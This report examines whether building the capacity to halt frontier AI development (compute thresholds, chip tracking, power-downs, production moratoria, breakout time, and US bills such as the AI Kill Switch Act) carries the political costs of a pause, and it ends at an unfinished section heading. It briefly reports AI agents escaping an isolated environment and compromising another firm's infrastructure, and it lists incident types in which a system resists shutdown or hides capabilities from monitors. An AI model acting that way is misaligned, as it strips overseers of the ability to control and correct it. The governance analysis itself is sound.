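# Whether an AI off switch needs most of what a pause would need

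## The off-switch proposal and the objection to it

An AI off switch is the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Its advocates, who include researchers, some lawmakers and many people in the industry, want governments to build that ability before anyone decides to use it. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people in the industry had signed a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for a slowdown. The proposal seems to require less than a pause does, which is much of its appeal. Critics argue that a halt nobody can evade requires so much to be set up beforehand that preparing for one is nearly as hard politically as imposing one.

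### How developers make frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, a program feeds the network huge quantities of text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on instructions and practice tasks. Running the finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own research, is called inference.

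Training and inference both require so much arithmetic that only specialised processors can do it affordably. Developers buy or rent tens of thousands of these AI chips and house them in data centres, connected by fast links because the chips must keep exchanging results during training. "Compute" means the computing power these chips provide. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 H100s working for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

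A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. If a law set one at 10²⁶ FLOP, the 10,000 chips would cross it after about 290 days, and 30,000 chips after about 96. To tell whether a company has broken the rule, an inspector therefore needs to know not only how many chips it owns but also what they did and for how long. Checking that another party is keeping an agreement is called verification, and it accounts for much of the difficulty of stopping AI development.

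Compute is nonetheless the usual place to intervene. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give the standard reasons: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of chips are hard to hide, they can be counted, and few firms make them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told a Canadian parliamentary committee that essentially one company builds the chips, using machines from one other company and designs from a handful (evidence reproduced on openparliament.ca). Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that governments would find research on algorithms, the other main ingredient, much harder to monitor or prevent, and that as algorithms improve, any compute outside their control becomes more potent. Compute therefore does give governments a means of control, but one that may weaken with time, as Barnett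 and Scher also acknowledge.

### Kill switch, off switch, pause

Public debate tends to confuse the option to pause AI development, a pause itself, and a kill switch for shutting down a misbehaving model. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a post that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. Pigman (2026) quoted that sentence for Agence France-Presse, but the article's headline, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, reported a call for the pause itself. Quartz (2026) was more careful and described a call for a coordinated mechanism. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Hall introduced the kill switch as an answer to calls for slower AI development, although shutting down a misbehaving model does not slow the people building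 its successor.

A kill switch shuts down one AI system that is already running. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare it to the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. An operator could cut off a single chip or a whole data centre, or block one network address or thousands, but broader shutdowns affect more bystanders. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to keep this narrow kind of switch. Shutting down a system can be trivial for a company that runs its own servers. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall, but he called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible.

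An AI off switch has to act on an entire activity, so whoever holds it must know where every large training run is, including undisclosed ones, and be able to stop them all and detect any that restart. A pause is the halt that follows when somebody uses the switch, kept in force by a regime of rules, monitoring, verification and enforcement. A government could have an off switch for decades without using it, or it could declare a pause without having one and be unable to tell who was complying.

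### MIRI's Off Switch and Halt

The fullest statement of the proposal is a research agenda that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. They believe that AI development on its present course will probably end in human extinction, because developers don't know how to give very capable systems acceptable goals. They propose a Halt, a global moratorium on frontier AI development and deployment that would last, perhaps for decades, until the field can justify confidence in going on. They recognize that governments are nowhere near agreeing to this, so for now they ask humanity to "preserve the option to halt". They call the infrastructure that would preserve it the Off Switch.

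Barnett and Scher define that infrastructure by its capacity to let a legitimate authority stop all dangerous AI activity worldwide for an extended period. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. They use the term more broadly than most, to include emergency shutdowns of individual systems, but they regard the capacity for a long halt as the part that matters. The Halt has up to three stages. Governments first deal with any acute danger, such as a system that has escaped its developers, then impose a short-term pause of months to years, and then a long-term moratorium. Some AI work would continue throughout, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as precedents, but acknowledge that neither fits well. The expected short-term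 gains from AI are far larger than those from the technologies these agreements covered, and the same data centre can be used for harmless or dangerous work, so a halt may need more intrusive monitoring than the earlier agreements did.

On this account, building the switch doesn't commit anyone to pressing it. A government that doubts the extinction argument might still want to be able to monitor and restrict advanced AI to protect against terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities. MIRI's *Summary*, a plainer restatement from April 2026, adds that the infrastructure could take years to build, so work should start now, without waiting for agreement that a halt is necessary.

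Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made the same distinction on 26 November 2025 before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. The committee's *Evidence* (2025) records an MP who had read MIRI's proposal asking him to say more about the off switch. "Branding is hard," Bourgon replied, explaining that building one "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development." He meant the capability to impose strenuous restrictions on the most powerful general systems if the political will appeared, but said that it had not. He said one could start listing the switch's parts from a model international agreement that MIRI had already sketched. The other witness, the privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain, asked whether legislators should put a moratorium on a type of technology "we're unable to define". His worry applies equally to the switch, because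 whoever builds it has to know what it is supposed to stop.

### The objection

Set out in steps, the case against the proposal looks like this:

1. A credible stop needs monitoring, verification, legal authority and enforcement.
2. These must exist before the decision to stop.
3. Building them brings the political costs of a pause.
4. So preparing to stop does not avoid those costs.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, put forward an early version of the first two premises in September 2023, in an online debate about whether to pause AI. He wrote that an immediate, temporary pause was impossible to monitor, let alone enforce, even if most parties agreed to it. A company or country that stopped alone would not be credible without assurances, and would give its least responsible rivals an advantage. Unlike the critics, Manheim concluded from this that governments should start building the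 capacity to monitor AI and clarify their legal powers, because it will be too late to begin once everyone agrees about the danger. Bensinger (2023), of MIRI, broadly agreed in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*. Supporters and critics of the proposal therefore both accept the first two premises and disagree mostly about the third.

Premise 1 is common ground but could still be wrong, and it depends heavily on the word "credible". The premise is hard to dispute for a long halt that binds rivals, and Anthropic accepts it in its own post. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes the company as requiring that each laboratory "can verify that the others have actually stopped", and calls the scheme an extremely complex form of arms control. The premise is easier to dispute for a short halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the 2023 debate, describes a pause in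 which the leading laboratory uses its lead over competitors to work on safety. In theory it could do that alone, with no treaty or inspectors, though cooperation would give it more time. Barnett and Scher similarly allow that the United States might pause by itself for a while if its lead were big enough. Evidence that a leader has months to spare, and that stopping for those months would achieve something, would count against premise 1. So would a case in which competitors kept to a burdensome restriction for years with no means of checking on each other.

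The relevant evidence for premise 2 is lead time, or how long each component takes to build once someone decides to build it. If officials could assemble a component quickly enough to meet the danger, it needn't exist beforehand. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks that without groundwork the world will either fail to coordinate or have to do it "via much worse mechanisms". He thus concedes that a late and ugly halt may be possible.

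There has been too little preparation even for the easier task of stopping one system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut power to an AI system that escaped its deployer's control tomorrow. They might not be able to find the hardware, and backup generators kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. This supports premise 2, but less strongly than it first appears, because a rogue system has to be stopped within hours or days, whereas a halt to development might still work if it took some weeks to start, depending on how close the next dangerous model is.

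The objection assumes that nearly every component must be developed well in advance, which fits poorly with MIRI's own agenda. Barnett and Scher expect that the infrastructure for a long moratorium will not be ready when a halt begins. They see the short-term pause as a way to buy time to build it, when there will be more political will and many more people working on the problem. A large part of the machinery would therefore come after the decision to halt. They also list as an open question which components need developing well in advance and which could follow at short notice. Delay does more harm to some components than to others. MIRI warns that controls on chips will become much less promising if the supply chain expands before anyone acts, but waiting does not weaken an unwritten statute in a comparable way.

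The political part of the objection depends on premise 3, and a little algebra shows what that premise has to assume. Let M be the political difficulty created by the machinery, including the intrusion into companies, the diplomacy, and the fear of what a government might do with central control over computing. Let F be the political difficulty of forgoing AI during a pause, which means delayed products, lost revenue and ground given up to rivals. The total difficulty of a pause is M + F. The total for preparing for one is sM + pF, where s is the share of M that arises before the decision to pause and p is how likely opponents think it is that the switch, once built, will be used. Premise 2 amounts to saying that s is close to 1. Even if it is, the two totals are close only when F is small compared with M or p is also close to 1. If M and F are equal, s is 1 and p is one in five, preparing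 is 60 per cent as difficult as pausing. If M is instead four times F, the figure is 84 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the arithmetic shows that the objection needs more than the observation that both projects use the same equipment.

There are reasons to think p is high. The people who proposed the switch say openly that they hope it will lead to a halt, so an opponent has good reason to treat it as the first step of a pause, and headlines like the one over Pigman's story encourage the same reading. Barnett and Scher themselves call buy-in from key decision-makers the most difficult hurdle to building an Off Switch, which is roughly what we would expect if premise 3 were true. However, part of M may not count at all. If governments are already tracking chips to enforce export controls, or collecting reports from developers to guard against terrorism, they have taken on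 that part for other reasons.

The strongest evidence against premise 3 would be politicians voting for the machinery while refusing a pause. Evidence for it would be companies and governments fighting modest monitoring as hard as they fight a moratorium. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks the case for "building the brakes" is strong in the ideal and that the hard questions are practical, especially between countries that don't trust each other. He also expects that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If it does, M and F will both be different by the time anyone wants to use the switch, and a component that can't get political support this year may get it easily in a crisis, provided there is still time to build it.

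## Choosing what the switch must stop

How much machinery an off switch needs depends on two choices governments would have to make before building it. The first is what to stop: new training runs, further training of existing models, inference, AI chip manufacturing, or research. The second is how selective to be. If hospitals and software firms are to keep using AI during a halt, someone has to distinguish their work from the forbidden kind. Much of the machinery serves only that purpose, so a switch that stopped everything could do without it.

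### Possible targets

Most designs aim to stop large training runs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the main reason, which is that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors who want to stop training can concentrate on large sites. To stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists, they would have to watch small clusters as well, and they could never be sure they had found every copy. The weights (the numbers adjusted during training) of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many different chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so even a company that had erased a model might be unable to prove it to a rival government.

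The right target therefore depends on when governments act. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, because he does not count them as catastrophically dangerous. But his definition covers any system that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build such a system, or be modified to do either. A model able to automate AI research would qualify even if it could harm nobody directly, and AI companies are racing to build such models. Once one exists, a switch that stops only training comes too late, and Barnett thinks that containing the model by policing inference may be prohibitively difficult.

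If a rule limits each training run separately, a developer can stay under the limit by splitting the work between the main run and post-training, the further training that follows it. The *Appendixes* to Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* close this gap by counting all the computation used in a model's original training, later training and data preparation, including the training of any larger model that supplied examples. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer who took a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and added another 2 × 10²⁶ would break the rule. To catch this, an inspector needs the model's whole history as well as one data centre's records for the last month. Aguirre would also limit the speed of inference to 10²⁰ FLOP a second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100s.

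Research is the hardest target to define. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher observes that AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data, so gains in one can offset limits on another. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. Scher examines more than twenty ways of checking that researchers obey them, including reviews of training code and international search warrants. MIRI's summary of his paper describes whistleblower protection as the easy one because it needs no new technology. A government that wanted only a short halt could leave research unrestricted, so it would not have to supervise what scientists work on and publish.

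### Thirty-five interventions and five plans

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a short workshop paper from July 2025, is the most systematic attempt to match technical interventions to plans for a halt. It lists 35 interventions that a halt might use, sorted into six groups, rates the readiness of each, and marks which ones five different plans would require. A high rating means that no technological hurdle stands in the way, and a medium rating means that real-world use would take significant effort. A low rating means that the intervention lacks even a functional prototype and that nobody has yet defined important aspects of it.

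| Group | Example | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments through makers and distributors | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip manufacturing | Verifiably shutting down a fab (a chip factory) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Compute monitoring | Restricting what a data centre can do | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Non-compute monitoring | Outside evaluations of models | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Limiting proliferation | Protecting model weights from theft | 2 | 2 | 2 |
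| Research | Keeping track of key researchers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **12** | **8** |

Three of the eight low-rated interventions depend on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip or server that report on its use or limit it. These three are location tracking by the chip itself, checks that new chips contain the agreed mechanisms, and monitoring through those mechanisms. The other five are monitoring through software, controls on consumer computers, automated auditors, models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for new purposes. Several of the eight would matter mainly in a selective halt, because they let an authority control how people use chips or models without shutting them down. Blunter tools tend to rate higher. Closing a fab in a way that others can verify rates high, while inspecting a working fab to check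 that it makes only permitted chips rates medium.

Barnett and colleagues devised two of the five plans. In *Last-minute Wake-up*, leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. Governments then deal with the emergency before imposing worldwide compute monitoring, strict limits on training, a ban on research that makes algorithms more efficient, and controls on releasing models. The *Chip Production Moratorium* stops the manufacture of new AI chips. Of the other three, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, combines national licensing with a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies on hardware-enforced limits and stricter legal liability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from dangerous projects by threatening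 sabotage.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that all five plans require substantial control over compute "through chip tracking, datacenter monitoring, or manufacturing restrictions". A plan might therefore need only one of these kinds of control. Most of the plans also depend on securing models and restricting their open release, and most rely on at least some interventions with a low rating. The three researchers describe these judgements as preliminary best estimates and note that the people who wrote the outside plans don't necessarily endorse them. The ratings also concern only engineering. Espionage and tracking the location and employer of leading researchers both rate high, though either could start a serious political fight.

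Last-minute Wake-up bears on premise 2 of the objection, that the machinery must exist before the decision to stop, because it describes a world where much of that machinery doesn't exist when the crisis comes. Barnett and colleagues think a halt might still be possible, and expect its form to depend on how far verification has progressed. Governments might permit some workloads that they could check, or they might have to shut chips off completely. On this account, much of the benefit of preparation is being able to keep useful AI running during a halt. Barnett and colleagues still think that governments must develop hardware-enabled mechanisms in advance, and that a halt will be difficult without significant effort now. Even a complete shutoff may not work in every emergency, since they say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a rogue system that had spread to personal computers.

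### The Pause Button

Another framework comes closer to the all-or-nothing picture behind the objection. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above a compute threshold by restricting access to chips. They sort ten mechanisms, most of them from earlier MIRI work, under three headings:

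- Technical: ceilings on a chip's total computation, licences that a chip needs in order to keep working, fixed groups of chips, and locks on models.
- Traceability: monitoring of key materials, a global compute registry, identity checks on customers, and chain-of-custody records.
- Regulatory: export controls and limits on production.

They compare these headings to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if it loses one. Under each heading, somebody must also set rules, enforce them and check compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues illustrate this cycle with taxation, where a tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors later look for evasion.

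If a halt needs all three legs of the tripod, the objection has a strong case on how much governments must set up. But Barnett and colleagues treat production limits, which are only half of one leg, as a plan that might work alone. The two groups differ mostly because their aims differ. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop runs above a threshold while permitted computing continues, so they need chips that can enforce limits on their own use. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready to deploy.

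Their long list also omits methods for finding hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the Pause Button, on which Koopmanschap had worked. It lists eight such methods, among them satellite surveillance, power monitoring, and whistleblower protection, and its table marks none of them as part of the Pause Button. An effective version of that design would therefore need more machinery than the proposal specifies.

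### Switching everything off

A blanket power-down would cut the electricity to every large cluster of AI chips, whatever the chips were doing. Governments would need to know where the clusters were, be able to disconnect them, and keep inspectors or instruments on site to confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten use this as the fallback for their whole scheme: if monitoring cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, operators switch the chips off, and if doubt remains, they shut down the facility. Barnett likewise describes a power-down as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states checking that the hardware has no power.

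A power-down's great advantage is that inspectors can see whether a chip is off. They don't need the methods researchers are still developing to tell training from inference, and they don't need to approve training runs or re-run a company's declared work to check it. A power-down also partly answers Antoine Guilmain's complaint to the Canadian committee about restricting a technology that legislators can't define, because the law would have to define a kind of chip, which is easier than defining a kind of AI. MIRI's model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that present-day AI chips stand out by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised components for multiplying matrices.

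A power-down would stop everything that people use those chips for. Barnett points out that this would eliminate the economic benefits of inference and make restraint significantly more costly. A government could exempt hospitals or emergency services, but each exemption would bring back some of the sorting that a power-down avoids, because somebody would have to check that the hospital's chips were being used for hospital work. A power-down also wouldn't help with chips that nobody has found, since an inspector can't disconnect a cluster without knowing where it is.

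The cost of such a shutdown also makes it less credible, because a leader might never order one short of a disaster. Companies that expect this reluctance have little reason to change their plans. Koopmanschap and Barten see better verification partly as a way to build political support, since it would let permitted work continue.

### Stopping the manufacture of chips

A moratorium on chip production would freeze the supply of compute without restricting how it is used. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could verify this easily and independently, because they would only need to confirm that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. They add that one country might be able to impose it unilaterally as a last resort. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that global regulation of chip fabs could also delay brain emulation, another route to machine intelligence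 in which a computer runs a simulated human brain.

Inspectors can monitor chip production much more easily than chip use, because production depends on a handful of factories and their equipment, while millions of chips have already gone to customers. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the online material for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the advanced processors inside AI chips. Most of those chips use a manufacturing process that probably runs at only two or three plants. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Koopmanschap and Barten count three producers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). A lithography machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions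 of dollars, while an H100 costs about $30,000, according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*.

Some of the tools already exist, though they were created for other reasons. PC Gamer's *The world's largest chipmaker could flip a kill switch* cites a Bloomberg report that ASML and TSMC can remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines in Taiwan, a precaution against invasion. The two companies therefore have the technical means to stop a large part of production, but no government gains the authority to make them do it. For ordinary monitoring, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes inspectors and cameras in the fabs, employee interviews, stock audits, and records that track components between firms.

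A moratorium also involves a choice about selectivity, because some plants make both AI chips and phone chips. Governments could close whole production lines, or let them run and check what they produce. *If Anyone Builds It* considers such checks feasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats a complete ban on new AI chips as the alternative if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban lowers the risk that someone diverts chips, but it gives up any uses those chips could have had outside AI research and development. Inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs had switched to other products or closed.

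A moratorium's main weakness is that it leaves existing chips running. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues thought the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet. They expected the amount of AI compute to grow tenfold within two years, and said the plan's effectiveness would depend on how soon governments acted. Much of those two years has now passed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A developer with a million H100-equivalent chips, running at 40 per cent of peak performance, could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days.

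A moratorium imposed now would therefore limit how large training runs could become, but many very large ones could continue. The stock of chips would shrink as they failed, perhaps over several years, though owners who couldn't replace their chips would have good reason to keep them running. Meanwhile, better algorithms would get more out of each chip. Barnett and colleagues thought a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing compute or research. That is plausible only if present chips, with the algorithms of the next few years, can't produce dangerous AI.

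### Breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country that abandons its commitments would need to make enough material for a bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. For an AI halt, the equivalent is the time a violator would need to rebuild the capacity the halt removed. It has to be longer than the time others need to detect the violation and respond.

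A production moratorium does best on breakout time. According to If Anyone Builds It, copying the advanced chip supply chain would probably take over a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. A state that left the agreement would have its existing chips but little prospect of making many more. This is also why MIRI's model treaty is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips. The treaty presumes approval for chip sales between members, because chips typically last only a few years, but not for sales of the machines that make them. The drafters worry that a country might join, build its own supply chain under the treaty's protection, and then withdraw.

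A power-down has a much shorter breakout time, because the chips are still in their racks and somebody only has to restore the electricity. After that, the owner of a million H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 29 days, and the owner of 100,000 in about 290. Moving the chips into storage under foreign guard would lengthen the delay. Destroying them would lengthen it further, possibly by years if production had also stopped, but governments could then never turn them back on.

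Breakout time is also harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Developers can use a model that is close to a dangerous capability to speed up the remaining work, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up the enrichment of the rest. If a halt permits more advanced models, the time left for others to react may therefore shrink faster than expected. A government that needs a year's warning should plan for much more than that.

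### The same halt designed three ways

Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in Aguirre's example. The table shows what they would need for a blanket power-down, a training cap, or a production moratorium.

| | Blanket power-down | Training cap | Production moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | All work on large clusters of AI chips | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Manufacture of new AI chips |
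| What continues | Computing on other hardware | Inference and smaller training runs | Anything that existing chips can do |
| Finding existing chips | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Watching chip production | Needed, or new chips escape the halt | Needed | Needed |
| Checking workloads | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Restricting research | Needed if the halt is long | Needed after a few months | Helpful |
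| Breakout time | Time to restore power and finish a run | Time to finish a run | Over a decade for new chips, none for existing ones |

The training cap needs the most machinery. In Barnett's version, governments ban runs above the threshold, gather all clusters over a certain size into monitored data centres, check what the chips do there, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would weaken the threshold. Each state must also let others verify all of this. Aguirre would enforce more of the cap through the hardware itself. Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, about 1,000 H100s at their peak, would need regular permission from a remote "governor". *Keep the Future Human* also describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, and licences that each cover a small amount of computation and that an authority can decline to renew.

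Researchers outside MIRI also expect this to take time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Verifying rules on AI development and deployment in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One such scheme requires special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, that can check data without revealing it.

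Even so, Aguirre doesn't require all of this to be in place before the halt. In his example, the US government begins by asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, it requires them to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and makes chip manufacturers meet new hardware requirements, many of which could be applied to existing chips through software updates. Negotiations with China and other chipmaking countries lead to an international agency, which starts receiving reports directly from the hardware later still. This sequence contradicts premise 2 for the opening months, but the pause would depend on trust during that time. The US warns other countries that it may lift its pause if they don't take similar steps, but at that point it would have little way to check whether they had.

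The production moratorium needs the least machinery, but in this example it doesn't enforce the agreed limit. A developer that already had enough chips could cross 10²⁷ FLOP the day after the moratorium began, or do so several times a year. Governments that chose the moratorium would have to accept a slower race instead of a halt, or add controls on existing chips, which would bring back most of the machinery they had hoped to avoid.

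The power-down does enforce the limit, at least on the chips that governments can find, and it could also weaken the objection. In the earlier example, with a one-in-five chance of use, preparing was 84 per cent as hard as pausing when the machinery was four times as difficult politically as giving up AI. That might be true of a selective cap. If a power-down reverses the ratio, because the machinery is simple and the losses are enormous, the figure drops to 36 per cent. The ratios are invented, but they show that the objection is strongest against the carefully targeted halt that would do the least damage to ordinary users.

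Selective machinery has one political advantage over cruder machinery. Barnett argues that the infrastructure for stopping AI development is largely the same as the infrastructure for slowing or steering it, for instance by requiring certain safety techniques. A government could therefore justify much of the cost of workload checks and chip tracking for reasons unrelated to a halt. It would be harder to justify a plan to cut the power to every large AI data centre that way.

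## Giving someone the legal power to order a stop

Before any of these halts could begin, an official would have to order companies to stop, and the law would have to require them to obey. Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. Several bills would create narrower powers, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a law meant for something else to take two frontier models offline.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

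The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to a cyber incident that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI agents had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The published draft is dated 13 July, so the sponsors may have started writing it before they heard about the incident.

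The Act would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak performance. Because the threshold is set in dollars, it corresponds to more FLOP when chips become cheaper to rent. A system would be covered only if the company operating it also offers it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

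Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of these:

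- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions) or other structured testing don't count.

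After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of receiving the order, but asking doesn't suspend the order. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Once the company confirms compliance, the department must verify it through an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review.

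A company that defied the order would risk fines of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. For one earning $60 billion a year, it is about 12 per cent of daily revenue, and the company might prefer to pay that for a while rather than stop. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

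### What the Act would leave running

The Act's kill switch would not amount to an off switch, because the Secretary could act only after an incident and only against the company concerned. If government testers found that the next generation of models would be too dangerous to build, the Secretary could not order a stop on that basis, because a finding from structured testing doesn't count as an incident. Even after a real disaster, an order to one company would leave its competitors free to continue unless they had incidents too.

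The other large gap is training, because the four abilities that companies must maintain all concern running a model or giving people access to it. A developer could therefore obey an order to shut down one model while training its successor on the same chips. The Secretary might try to stop the training too, since the Act requires proportionate action that "may include" the listed abilities, which leaves room for others. The company would presumably reply that Congress listed inference and access but left out training.

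The Act might not cover a developer's most advanced model if the developer kept it for its own researchers, because it would not be offering the model to third parties. This matters for a halt because the models Barnett's plan aims to stop include those that can automate AI research. The Secretary could perhaps close this gap by revising the definitions, and in doing so would have to consider capabilities relevant to national security. But a company could challenge a revision that removed a condition Congress had written into the law.

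### Competing proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls a kill switch bill. Its name and the press coverage suggest that it would provide an emergency stop for AI systems, not limit building them. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasted it with Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley, none of which looked close to a vote.

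On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that his office said would accelerate independent oversight and "advance the creation" of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues include the order in their list of kill switch proposals, but the switch has yet to be created. An executive order of this kind mainly directs state agencies, and California would probably need new legislation to punish companies that refused to shut down a system.

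A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Sanders's office also presented it as a temporary pause on advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The obvious objection, given in the headline, is that this definition would cover AI that already exists. Of these proposals, only this one is plainly about development. But passing it would itself be the decision to pause, so it would not let lawmakers prepare for a pause and decide later.

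Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would make it hard for the government to block a model. The government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

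| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for stopping | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | None, because the ban is permanent |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A court | Congress, by passing the bill |
| What stops | One company's system | One model | Superintelligence, and advanced development for a time |
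| Use in a halt | Could stop a dangerous deployed model | Could do the same, if a judge agreed in time | Would begin the halt itself |

### The export-control letter of June 2026

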